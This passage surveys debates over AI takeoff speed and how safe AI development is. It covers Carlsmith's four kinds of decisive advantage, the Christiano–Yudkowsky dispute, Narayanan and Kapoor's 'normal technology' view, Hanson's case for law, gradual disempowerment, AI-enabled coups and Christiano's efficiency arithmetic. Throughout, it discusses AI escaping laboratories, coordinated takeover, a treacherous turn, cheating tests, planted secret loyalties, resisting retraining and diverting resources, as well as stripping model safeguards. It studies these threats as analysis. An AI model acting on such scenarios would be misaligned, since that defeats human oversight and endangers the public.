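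Performance on single tasks improves less smoothly, though some apparent jumps come from the way researchers score the tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. As its reliability on each step rises from 50% to 90% to 99%, its success rate on the whole task rises from about 0.1% to 35% to 90%. A researcher who measured only finished tasks would see a leap, even though the model was improving steadily on each step. This explanation is only partly reassuring, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, because people often care about whether the whole task gets done. A ten-step cyberattack, for example, does no damage until all the steps succeed.

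Another weakness they mention is that someone outside the laboratory might invent a better way of using a model already on the market. The model's users would then gain abilities that the developer's safety tests never covered, even though the model had not changed.

None of this limits how fast AI improves in calendar time. Suppose each new generation of AI takes the same amount of research, and each doubles the research a laboratory can do in a month. If the first generation takes 12 months, the second takes 6, the third takes 3, and so on. Ten generations take just under two years, and the last five arrive within about three weeks. Progress would still be continuous in Shah and colleagues' sense, because every step is the same size relative to the research behind it.

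They consider such a feedback loop plausible and warn that it could leave very little calendar time to notice and fix problems. They propose having AI do more and more of the safety research as well, so that three weeks might produce as much safety work as several years do now. They admit that nobody can yet predict whether automation will speed up safety research as much as it speeds up everything else.

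This remedy helps developers far more than anyone outside the laboratory. A laboratory's AI systems could run thousands of safety experiments in three weeks, but a parliament could not pass a law in that time. So developers may be able to learn from each system even when institutional checks are too slow. The outcome would then depend on how well they learn.

For ordinary technologies, Shah and colleagues favor releasing a product in stages, watching for harm and then tightening the rules. For harms on the scale of humanity, they think it would be too late to tighten the rules afterward. They point to the Manhattan Project, where scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and ruled that out by calculation before they tested a bomb. This is close to what MIRI's author asks of OpenAI, although physicists in the 1940s had a much better theory of nuclear reactions than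 anyone now has of AI.

### Four kinds of decisive advantage

Joe Carlsmith has tried to define a "first critical try". In a trivial sense, anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is making one, since it might contain a deadly poison, but the chance is so small that nobody worries. The word "first" also adds little, since a person who wants to avoid some failure forever has to avoid it on every later try too.

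He also notes that people sometimes get hard things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, usually by practising in similar conditions with lower stakes. AI developers can learn from any failure that people survive, including a system's failed attempt to take over. He thinks the serious worry is that developers may learn too little from safe settings about dangerous ones, which is separate from the claim that a critical try exists.

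Success may not always depend on the developer's skill. Suppose a developer sees a 10% chance that a new system is only pretending to share the developer's goals. This kind of training may never produce pretence, in which case any reasonable version of it would have been safe. The developer would still be taking a terrible risk by going ahead without knowing.

Carlsmith ties the first critical try to a decisive strategic advantage. Until AI systems have this advantage, people are safe from a takeover because the systems can't carry one out. Once they have it, people are safe only if the systems don't choose to take over. He distinguishes four forms of this advantage.

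| Kind of advantage | What AI systems could do | What disaster requires | How people might prevent the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One system could take over without help from other AI systems | That system tries | Keep the rest of the world strong compared with any one system |
| Coordinated | A group of systems could take over by working together | Every system in the group tries, and they coordinate | Rely less on AI agents for defense, and keep them from coordinating |
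| Short-term correlated | A group could disempower people if each system sought power separately within a short period | All of them do so in that period, even without contact | Very hard, since cutting off contact is not enough |
| Long-term correlated | A group could do the same over a long period | All of them do so in that longer period | Notice and correct each case before the next one |

Carlsmith thinks people have a real chance of preventing a unilateral AI takeover and should try to. If one company's AI escaped, it would face well-defended computer networks, armed forces and other companies' AI systems, which together might stop it. These defenses would fail if one system became far more capable than everything else, which is one reason a very fast takeoff is dangerous.

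Keeping the world strong may require people to rely on AI, however. They may need a superhuman AI to guard their networks against a superhuman AI hacker, and an army that uses AI may be the only defense against another such army. The more people rely on AI systems to restrain each other, the more power those systems hold as a group. A defense that stops one system from gaining an advantage on its own may therefore help many systems gain one by coordinating. People could reduce this problem by using simpler tools that they can check themselves, or by preventing AI agents from making plans in private. Carlsmith expects the second measure to work on systems somewhat more capable than people, but doubts that it would work on much stronger ones.

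AI systems could also overwhelm people without agreeing to act together. One system might escape from a laboratory and copy itself onto computers across a country, and an unrelated system might then do the same elsewhere. People may contain the first before the second escapes if the escapes are six months apart, but may fail to contain either if they are only a few days apart. A war, a natural disaster, or the sight of one system rebelling could give many systems a reason to act at once.

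A shared cause can make AI systems far more likely to fail at the same time. Suppose five systems could disempower humanity only if all five sought power in the same month, and each has a 10% chance of seeking power that month. If those chances are independent, the probability that all five act is 1 in 100,000. If all five have the same hidden flaw and the same event triggers it, the probability is close to 10%. Five companies that use similar data and training methods could easily end up with the same flaw.

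The outcome depends on a single system's design only in the unilateral case. In the other cases, it depends on several designs, perhaps from several companies. This can help, because if a takeover needs every member of a group, one well-designed system that refuses to join is enough to stop it.

### Learning something and learning enough

Christiano accepts that there will be a first critical try. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he complains that Yudkowsky often conflates this with the claim that people can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano thinks they can learn a great deal. Researchers can build and study small models of alignment failures, and they can study deception before any system is good enough at it to be dangerous.

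He also disputes the order of events that would make OpenAI's plan lethal. He expects AI systems to suggest ideas, find problems in them and propose changes well before they can double the pace of AI research. He thinks that by the time they can double it, they should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly. He grants that this does not solve the problem, since AI systems might fail at alignment just as people have. But it weakens the argument that self-improving AI would quickly become dangerous while alignment research made no progress.

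In the same list, Christiano concedes a lot to the other side. He thinks that once AI has large effects on the world, it could change the world beyond recognition within years, and possibly within months. Companies can probably sell valuable AI products without solving alignment, so they may not be forced to solve it until it is too late. He concludes that this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but has much less effect on the scientific one. His disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore mostly about what researchers could find out. He is fairly gloomy about whether companies and governments would act on what they found.

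Yudkowsky answers the charge in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) by saying that NASA did learn things from earlier space probes that helped Mars Observer, but not enough to save it. A commenter on the essay compares the dispute to a painter who asks whether they will sell enough paintings to cover this month's rent. Telling the painter that selling paintings brings in money doesn't answer the question. Another commenter reread Yudkowsky's 2022 list, in which he grants that people can gather information from weaker systems. The commenter found the list extremely negative about how useful that information is for aligning dangerous systems, and so judged Christiano's wording only a mild exaggeration.

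Sam Marks, a researcher, restated his position in reply to the essay. He thinks that each new level of AI ability brings some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work on weaker systems can change that chance substantially. How much it changes depends on how long people have the weaker systems, how well they use that time and how closely those systems resemble the stronger ones. A fast takeoff shortens the time and probably means people use it less well. If it also means bigger steps between systems, the weaker systems will resemble the stronger ones less.

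Both sides treat the question as one of degree, and several commenters reasonably objected that the essay gives no way to estimate the degree for AI. Mars Observer shows that careful engineers can learn a lot and still fail, but it gives no basis for estimating how much a developer will learn from the next language model.

One reason for optimism is that developers can move to more capable systems in steps. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, an online review of Yudkowsky's 2022 list, argues that developers only have to get safely from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and then to the next model, so the alignment methods for GPT-3 don't need to work on GPT-5.4. Christiano argued in 2022 that developers train their systems continuously as ability rises, so their methods don't have to carry over across one huge gap in ability.

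A commenter on the review replies that danger may not rise in step with ability. It could stay at zero until ability reaches a certain level and then climb steeply. An AI that starts 50 units below that level and gains one unit a month would look harmless for about four years, and each month's tests would seem to confirm that the methods work. A few months later, a model only slightly better than the last might cheat on its tests and copy itself out of the laboratory. The argument works best against developers who count only harm that has already happened. Those who look for early attempts at deception might get some warning, provided that weaker systems make such attempts and do so badly enough to be caught.

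### Leaving the next generation well placed

AI systems may eventually design their own successors, and researchers disagree about how far ahead the first design has to work. According to Rohin Shah, who later led the DeepMind paper, MIRI wants an AI that tries to do what people want and also builds its successors well. Christiano asks for less. He would count alignment a success if it left the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as people were in when building them, according to Bergal (2019), who interviewed him for AI Impacts. In the *Alignment Newsletter*, Shah gives the reasoning that the next generation will know more and be more intelligent, so it will be better able to deal with the generation after that.

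The people who write a country's constitution are in a similar position. They can't foresee every law the country will need in two hundred years, but they can let later generations amend the constitution and try to make sure that nobody takes that power away.

A researcher interviewed by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, describes moving toward the same idea. The researcher used to think that an AI would have to understand exactly what people want over the very long term, but later came to think that it mostly needs to respect people's short-term preferences well enough for them to stay informed, stay in control and change course. Such an AI would need to stop when told to and know what counts as misleading people today, but it would not need to know what people will value in 2200.

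The weaker goal still has to be met many times in a row. If every handover carries the same risk, disaster eventually becomes almost certain, but it can remain unlikely if each generation is better than the last at aligning its successor. For example, if the first handover has a 5% chance of going wrong and each later one has half the risk of the one before, the chance that all of them succeed stays above 90%, however many there are. The risk would fall like this only if each generation's skill grew faster than the difficulty of aligning the next, and nobody knows whether it would.

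A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay doubts that safety would keep passing from one system to the next, arguing that it is much easier to build one AI that loves people than to ensure that many competing AIs only ever build loving successors. Marks expects the dangerous rounds to end either in catastrophe or when people hand the work over to AI systems that will handle it properly from then on. If he is right, people don't have to plan for an endless series of rounds themselves, but they do have to judge correctly when an AI is ready to take over.

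Shah and colleagues see the same need. Their methods don't aim to make superintelligence safe, and they expect already aligned AI systems to help with that later. Their first line of defense is to train a system to share its developer's aims, and their second is to limit what the system can do if it doesn't. Only the first can support a chain in which each system helps align the next. Limits may stop a misaligned system from causing harm, but they can't make it do honest research, and a subtly sabotaged plan for aligning the next AI could be very hard to detect.

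Initial design therefore becomes important again when people first trust an AI system to align its successors. That system's mistakes may pass to every later system, so it needs a much better design than the first chatbot, which can be poorly designed because people will replace it. Iteration gives people more time to prepare the later system's design and more evidence to base it on.

### Who meets the problems first

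Takeoff speed also affects who does the learning. Shlegeris (2022) argues in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* that if takeoff is fast, the danger never looks much more obvious than it did when he was writing. In that case, he argues, most alignment research comes from the small group who already worry about catastrophe, and their job is to solve a technical problem before AGI arrives.

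If takeoff is slow, powerful AI is a big part of the world before AGI exists, and many alignment problems first appear in products that can't threaten humanity. A bank whose AI agent lies about its work has a commercial reason to fix the problem. Industry therefore does much alignment research by default, and people who worry about catastrophe should look for what industry will miss. Shlegeris calls this a "weird collaboration across time" with later engineers who may be less cautious or plan less far ahead.

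He changed his mind about some well-known research proposals for this reason. One was debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge so that each exposes the other's errors. He had thought ordinary developers would never come up with such ideas. He now expects them to use simple versions anyway, since asking one AI to check another is obvious. The research that remains useful is working out in advance where those methods will stop working.

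Shah's optimism depended heavily on this. Years before the DeepMind paper, he put the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe from AI at around 90%, even without extra work by people focused on the long-term future. He put the chance of doom at 70% if takeoff was discontinuous, though he was much less sure of that figure. Together, these estimates imply that he gave a discontinuous takeoff a probability of at most one in seven.

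A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* reports that Christiano now gives only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff by his own test, which measures how quickly the world economy doubles. This weakens Shlegeris's argument about a slow world less than it may seem to, because that argument requires only that weaker systems show the problems first. AI agents can misbehave in thousands of companies long before world output has doubled.

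Even then, the companies have to fix the problems properly. Shah told his interviewers he expected researchers to do so, because nobody wants to build an unaligned AI, and he thought this was probably where he and the pessimists disagreed. In the newsletter, he describes MIRI's view as being that the problem is so hard that trial and error will produce only solutions that appear to work. A system may sell just as well if a patch hides a fault instead of fixing it, and a company under pressure from its rivals may not wait to find out which the patch has done.

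## The view that safe projects do not make a safe society

Some researchers think society could be in great danger even if the patches work and every company learns to build AI systems that follow instructions faithfully. In their view, so much would still depend on who gave the instructions and on what the systems did in combination. These researchers agree on little else, and while some fear human extinction, others worry much more about inequality and the abuse of power.

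### Good research in careless hands

Andrew Critch argued in 2024 that there is no technical problem, including alignment, whose solution is sure to help humanity. In his view, many researchers would like to find one so that they don't have to think about corporate ethics or geopolitics, but whether an advance makes the world safer depends on who uses it and what they do with it.

His first example is an obedient AI, which will help a careless company write the code for an unsafe one. Coding assistants are now commonly used this way. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, helps developers understand what they are building, so it also helps them build faster and may intensify the race between them. A truthful AI gives accurate answers to everyone, including people working on dangerous systems.

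Critch adds that alignment research nearly always speeds up AI development as a whole. Companies can sell a model sooner if it does what customers want, and their own engineers get more done with it. He thinks speed can sometimes help, because if powerful AI arrives late, the world may by then have so many spare computer chips that AI could improve abruptly. He was also glad that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because it helped the public understand what was coming. He advises researchers to work out who will use their results and for what.

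One reader replied that this depends on what "alignment" means. If an obedient AI helps someone destroy the world, we would naturally say that alignment succeeded and things went wrong anyway. The reader's more important point is that whether a technique makes society safer depends on how likely each kind of catastrophe is. Suppose there is a 20% chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals, and a 5% chance from AI that obeys the wrong people. A new technique halves the first risk but raises the second by half, because it makes AI more useful to everybody. The total falls from 25% to 17.5%, even if the inventor never thought about who would use the technique. If the two starting figures were swapped, the total would rise from 25% to 32.5%.

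The reader accepted that no technique is certain to help. But the more a researcher fears misaligned AI, the less Critch's point should change what they work on. Another reader thought that about half of the ways AI could go wrong would involve technically successful alignment, and added that the problem matters more if takeoff is slow.

Another reply is to build AI that aims at human flourishing instead of simply deferring to its user. Critch shares this aim but doubts that anyone can tell whether technical work will serve it without some idea of how businesses and governments will use the result. One commenter imagined an AI that would study human values and converge on the truth about them, regardless of who built it. The commenter admitted that this requires strong assumptions, including that there is an objective truth about human values. A company would also have to choose to sell a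 product that sometimes overruled its customers.

Even research meant as a warning can help or harm safety. Some researchers have stripped the safeguards from a publicly available model to show how weak those safeguards were. One commenter on Critch's argument considered such demonstrations overwhelmingly positive. Another pointed out that this was true only because the researchers published their results. If a shady company had done the same work and kept it private, it would only have had a method for removing safeguards.

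### What a model cannot see

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to ordinary crime in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). A phishing email might tell an accountant that a project is due tonight and ask them to open an attachment. A genuine reminder could use the same words. Only the attachment is malicious, and the criminal never shows it to the model. The only way to guarantee that the model never writes a phishing email would be to have it refuse to write emails.

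Disinformation works in much the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media which found that true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A model that never wrote a false sentence could still summarize real news stories for a propagandist, who would add the misleading context later.

They conclude that the main defenses against misuse have to be outside the model, where criminals use its output. Email scanners and lists of malicious websites stop phishing messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. A company that hosts a model can also look back over hundreds of requests from one account, which is much easier than judging each request as it arrives.

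Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions to their rule, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They first listed sexual images of adults made without consent as another exception. A reader pointed out that the model cannot determine whether the person in the picture consented, so this was an example of the rule. They corrected the essay, but added that many developers refuse to generate any nude images, which they consider a worthwhile trade-off.

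That correction is close to Cullen O'Keefe's reply in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. A model that lacks context can still refuse a whole category of requests if few people would lose much by it. A ban on nude images, for example, would deprive people of much less than a ban on writing emails, which would be absurd. The disagreement is narrower than the two titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't regard work on models as useless.

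In the phishing example, the model also does only one small part of a crime. If a criminal asks a single AI agent to find a victim, write the email, take over the account and hide the traces, the agent has enough context to recognize the crime and could refuse. A more careful criminal might divide the job among several agents and tell each one nothing about the others, which would make it harder for even well-trained models to recognize the crime and stop it.

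Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about misuse. They think it applies less strongly to other failures, and it hardly applies to the one that worries Yudkowsky, an AI that secretly seeks power. Such an AI would be dangerous wherever people used it.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor extended their argument to the future of AI as a whole in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously but stayed under human control. They expect AI's largest effects to take decades.

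They reject fast takeoff mainly because a new capability in the laboratory takes time to affect society, a delay the RAND study also describes. Most benefits and harms come when people put AI to use, and organizations take a long time to change how they work. On this view, even unlimited progress in the laboratory would not bring sudden change outside it.

An earlier paper listed about 50 uses of software to predict how individuals would behave or fare, such as whether a defendant would commit another crime. Most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. Safety is one reason newer methods are adopted slowly. A sepsis prediction tool from the company Epic seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could use the doctor's own diagnosis.

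Self-driving cars show a similar delay. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but cars took more than two decades to improve through a comparable cycle of practice, because mistakes on the road can kill people. Popular products also spread slowly when measured by hours of use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

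This is good evidence about hospitals, courts and roads, where cautious institutions decide what to allow. It is weaker evidence about an AI company using its own systems for AI research, since the company needs no outside permission and a failed experiment rarely hurts anyone. In Davidson's terms, the evidence bears on impact takeoff much more than on capability takeoff. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI, because it involves secret capabilities and needs separate study. This is a serious gap, since armed force is the most direct way for a small group to turn better AI into power over everyone else.

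Narayanan and Kapoor's plan for safety starts from a causal chain in which greater capability gives AI systems more power, and people then lose control of them. Yudkowsky doubts that people could keep a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so he thinks its goals have to be right. Narayanan and Kapoor would let capability rise and focus on limiting the systems' power. Much of this is ordinary security engineering. An agent that books travel might have access to one calendar and a small budget, with an automatic cutoff if it spends unusually fast. They don't want a person to approve every action, because the reviewer would start approving actions without checking them, or the company would lose business to a less careful rival.

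Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show this. Similarly, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, but it was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that if someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as fast as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with anything important.

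The paperclip example answers the worry about an AI that takes orders too literally, but it does little to address the worry about a treacherous turn, because a system that hid its aims would pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to detect lies, and that a system that deceived its testers would still face hardened networks. These are real advantages, though they would shrink if one system became much more capable than everything defending against it.

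Companies also need a reason to be careful. Among self-driving car companies, safety and success went together. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise lost its license and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Social media turned out differently, because it is hard to trace a harm such as depression to a particular recommendation algorithm. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. Companies' self-interest will therefore protect society best against accidents that are easy to trace.

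"AI as Normal Technology" proposes resilience as its overall strategy, meaning preparation that limits the damage when something goes wrong. This includes stronger computer security, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. The paper opposes restricting advanced AI to a few approved organizations. If thousands of businesses depended on one model, a single flaw would expose them all, much as computer worms spread through machines running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

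They admit that this creates a dilemma. Making powerful models widely available helps prevent a monopoly, but it could also unleash an uncontrollable AI if their view of superintelligence is wrong. They recommend going ahead cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course is hard, though, because nobody can recall a model after people around the world have downloaded it.

### What changed in 2026

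In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously, but does not expect any laboratory achievement to suddenly put everyone out of work. An article published by O'Reilly quotes him as expecting even recursive self-improvement to follow the usual pattern of slow adoption. He therefore gives the exception more weight in the keynote than in the quoted remark.

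In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a nonprofit research group called STABL. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement, partly to get early warning of its effects. They describe alignment as one part of a broad set of defenses. They consider resilience the most neglected part and say it "must become central".

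The 2025 essay argued that people could stay in control of AI without drastic policy interventions, whereas the 2026 announcement calls for "dramatic institutional change" to adapt to it. Kapoor and colleagues still think that people and organizations will change more slowly than AI, and that this will limit how fast AI transforms society. But they now criticize people who treat existing institutions as fixed, as well as people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle. If institutions both slow AI's effects and urgently need repair, society's safety depends on how quickly people can repair them.

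### Hanson's case for many developers

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson defended a future with many competing developers in a series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints them. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself extremely fast.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to build better tools, keeps the improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He thought the closest real example was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build ever better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, years before most people had heard of them. In the early 1970s it lost most of its funding and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights as well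 as a few great ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought the comparison left out what would be new about AI. An AI could redesign the part of itself that does the improving, while Engelbart's tools did not change his engineers' brains.

Hanson distinguished an AI's architecture (its basic design) from its content (the mass of detailed knowledge and skill it has accumulated). If AIs improve mainly by gaining content, and developers share that content, the whole industry could grow very fast without one project getting far ahead of the others. To get that far ahead, a lone project would need a long run of deep insights about architecture that nobody else had. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million (2²⁰), and Hanson thought even that would be nowhere near enough to take over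 the world.

Yudkowsky expected sharing to be difficult because different AIs would represent what they know in different ways. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review, points out that developers now routinely reuse parts of one neural network in another. They can even merge two versions of a model by averaging the numbers inside them, and both practices favor Hanson.

He dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture. That claim has held up less well, since language models learn a great deal from raw text. But he also told Yudkowsky that an AI would have to inherit large parts of humanity's accumulated knowledge, and human writing contains much of it. Secrecy may be a bigger problem for his view. Shared methods stop the leader from pulling ahead only if other companies can learn them, and Narayanan and Kapoor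 saw signs in 2025 that the AI industry was becoming less open.

### Law without shared values

Hanson separated "product friendliness", whether an AI cooperates with its makers or rebels, from "project friendliness", whether the winners of a race treat the losers decently. Confusingly, what he calls product friendliness is close to what AI researchers mean by a safe project. He suggested that rival projects could reduce the danger to the losers by buying shares in each other, so that everyone would gain something whoever won. He took the idea from the board game *Imperial*, in which players are bankers during the First World War. A banker whose country is threatened can either fight or buy control of the country that threatens it.

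Yudkowsky said his main concern was product friendliness. An AI would have to keep the right goals through perhaps a billion changes to itself, and nobody knew the mathematics for that. He thought that unless someone worked it out, even well-meaning developers would be helpless.

Hanson put more trust in law. Large societies use property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among strangers with different values. He expected AIs to need similar institutions to deal with each other, so exterminating people would threaten institutions that benefited the AIs too. He thought developers should have to show, perhaps through insurance, that they could pay for harm done by their AIs, just as pit bull owners should for harm done by their dogs. Insurers who feared large claims would then test the systems and slow development where necessary.

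In *Prefer Law To Values*, a blog post that the Foresight Institute quotes, Hanson compares a future of highly capable robots to a country where someone plans to retire. A retiree may have few skills to offer, so they mostly need their neighbors to respect their property. In a vast, rich economy, even a modest human share could pay for a comfortable life.

Yudkowsky replied that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't leave each other behind than that AIs as a group won't leave people behind. He said that if the AIs had no built-in concern for people, they would all gain by agreeing to cut slow, defenseless humans out of the system. Hanson answered that it would be hard for them to do this while preserving the institutions that kept the peace among themselves.

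History gives Yudkowsky some support. Colonial governments often protected settlers' property carefully while taking land from the people who already lived there. Those legal systems survived because everyone knew whom they protected, and AIs could easily tell humans from AIs. Hanson's argument is stronger for a period in which AIs and people depend on each other for work, money and enforcement, but that period may end if people are no longer needed.

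### Losing influence gradually

David Krueger, who wrote with Critch on existential safety, has argued that alignment would not solve this problem. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger (2023) distinguished AI aligned with its developer, which risks extreme concentration of power, from AI aligned with its users, which might lead to something like anarchy. He asked his audience to imagine everyone waking up a thousand times smarter tomorrow. Many people would exploit loopholes that nobody is clever enough to use now, and existing laws and customs would probably be inadequate.

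Krueger also explained why companies would underinvest in safety. Suppose a developer could earn a billion dollars from a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. The developer's own risk of dying would be smaller than risks many people accept in daily life, but in a world of eight billion people, the expected death toll would be 8,000. The incentive is the same as in Critch's comparison with pollution, and many developers may face it at once.

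In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper, Jan Kulveit, Krueger and colleagues describe how people could lose control of society without any AI rebelling. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated, and a general strike can bring it down. If AI does most of the work, that reason weakens and a strike would achieve little.

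No one has to intend this outcome. Suppose a company replaces its accountants with AI because its competitors have, and then replaces its managers because they are too slow to supervise the AI accountants. If it kept its human staff, it would lose customers. The government adopts AI for similar reasons, and AI produces more and more of the news and entertainment that shape what voters want. Each system may do what its owner asks, while people as a whole have less and less influence over the overall result.

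One objection is that people would still have votes, so they could tax the companies that own the AI and share the money. Obedient AI might also warn them early about what they were losing. Kulveit and colleagues reply that political rights have rested partly on people's economic importance, and that wealthy companies can use their money to change the rules. A warning also does little for a firm that would go bankrupt if it were the only one to act on it.

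Nobody has yet seen an economy that barely needs human labor, and states that live on oil revenue offer only a rough comparison. Some of them depend little on their citizens' work and are less responsive to them. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one afterward, which suggests that strong institutions can survive such a change if people build them first. Narayanan and Kapoor regard inequality and democratic decline as very serious, but think such accumulating harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

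### Seizing power with obedient AI

Power could also pass to a few people suddenly. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, also from 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how the leaders of an AI project, or a head of state working with such a project, might seize control of a country. With obedient AI, they would not need human accomplices, who might refuse to take part.

A chief executive might also give the company's AI systems a secret loyalty, so that they worked normally for the army or the civil service until an order came. These systems could build the same loyalty into their successors. If the project kept its best AI for its own leaders, those leaders could use it to plan strategy, develop weapons or break into computer networks while nobody else had anything comparable.

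Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against helping with coups, checks for secret loyalties, and wider access to advanced capabilities. Some of these measures are part of a system's design, and others depend on people the leader doesn't control.

A fast takeoff makes a seizure of power more dangerous. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If AI capability doubles every year, the company's best system is about 1.2 times as capable as the rival's. If capability doubles every month, it is eight times as capable. Employees, courts and legislators also have less time to notice that a few people are gathering power.

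The effect of faster progress on gradual disempowerment is less clear. It could push people out of work before governments found another way to protect them, but disempowerment can also continue through decades of steady, well-understood progress. If AI capability rose quickly while adoption remained slow, a small group might seize power before people had lost much influence to AI in ordinary life. A fast takeoff therefore clearly increases the danger from a project's own leaders. A slow takeoff gives people more time to prevent their loss of influence, but also more time for that loss to happen.

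### When one project pulls far ahead

Most of these arguments depend on people outside the leading project still having some power. Hanson's law works only if several parties are strong enough to enforce it. Narayanan and Kapoor's defenses rely on networks and institutions that one AI can't overwhelm. If a single project pulled far enough ahead, its system's design and its owners' intentions might determine everyone's future, and an email filter or an insurance policy would make no difference. The distinction between a safe project and a safe society would then seem to matter little in practice.

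Hanson came close to accepting that safety depends on initial design if AI improves very fast. In his summary of Yudkowsky's scenario, one AI grows within weeks from unnoticed to overwhelmingly strong and needs little from the rest of the world, so only its values would make it treat others as more than raw material. But he disputed that one AI was likely to gain such a lead.

If it did happen, the objection would be right about where the danger lay, but design and the owners' intentions would still be separate problems. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the leading project's system obeys its owners and, if it does, a 70% chance that they use their power decently. If society has no other protection, it has a 56% chance of staying safe. Making the system perfectly obedient would raise that to 70%, but the remaining 30% risk would come from how the owners use their power.

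Designers might try to solve both problems by building an AI that refuses to help anyone seize power, including its owners. This would make the initial design matter even more. But the owners could retrain the AI to remove the refusal. If it resisted retraining, people could no longer correct its mistakes either, which is the fault that alignment researchers most want to avoid. The project could require several independent people to approve removing the refusal, but its safety would then depend on those people as well as on the AI.

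They would also need their authority before the project gained its lead, since the owners would have little reason to grant it afterward. Until then, a government has to choose a policy without knowing whether one project will win. Spreading powerful AI widely makes a monopoly less likely but gives more people the means to cause a disaster. If the government allows only a few projects, it can supervise each more closely, but one of them can more easily pull far ahead.

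## The view that design and coordination can make up for each other

A government in that position may not need a perfect design or perfect control over developers. Paul Christiano argues that progress on one can partly make up for weakness in the other. If safe AI costs little more than unsafe AI, mild laws and ordinary good sense may keep most people from using the unsafe kind. If it costs far more, people everywhere have to resist a strong temptation to use the unsafe kind. So how good the first design must be depends on how well people can coordinate, and very fast AI progress affects both.

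### What safety costs the user

Christiano set out this idea in *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an essay on the website Arbital. He calls a system efficient if it is as cheap and effective at its tasks as anything else people could build at the time. He calls it safe if it applies its efforts as its users would want, and in particular if they keep control of most of the money or influence it gains.

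Efficiency and safety are both matters of degree. If a safe system does a job for $100 and the best available system does it for $90, the safe one is 90% efficient. Safety is the share of a system's output that the user can expect to capture; the rest goes to other purposes.

An investor might have to choose between two trading systems. One is completely safe but only 60% efficient, so it earns $60 where the best system would earn $100. The other earns the full $100 but diverts $20 to its own ends, perhaps by renting computers that the investor never asked for. A selfish investor picks the unsafe system because it leaves them $80 instead of $60. Everyone else is then exposed to a system that gains another $20 each time it earns $100. Christiano adds that some people may choose an unsafe system because they share its aims, or because someone who does is paying them.

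### How a gap grows

The efficiency gap matters more over time because systems that earn more can reinvest more. Suppose unsafe systems start with 1% of the world's resources and safe systems start with the other 99%, which grows by 10% a year. Both reinvest everything they earn, and growth is proportional to efficiency.

| Efficiency of safe systems | Yearly growth of unsafe systems | Unsafe share after 10 years | Time until unsafe share reaches half |
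|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11% | 1.1% | over 400 years |
| 50% | 20% | 2.4% | 53 years |
| 25% | 40% | 10% | 19 years |
| 10% | 100% | 80% | about 8 years |

In the first row, unsafe systems still hold less than 2% after fifty years. In the last row, they overtake everyone else well before then. Christiano estimates that a tenfold productivity advantage in today's world would multiply a group's share of influence by 30 to 1,000 in a decade, depending on the growth rate used for comparison.

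The same figures indicate how much coordination each design needs. In the first row, governments could cancel the advantage by taxing away a tenth of the unsafe systems' returns. In the last row, they would have to take nine tenths, which would give the owners far more reason to hide. Catching most offenders would not help much. If inspectors shut down 99 of every 100 unsafe investments at the start, the remainder would still grow from 0.01% to half of all resources in just over 15 years.

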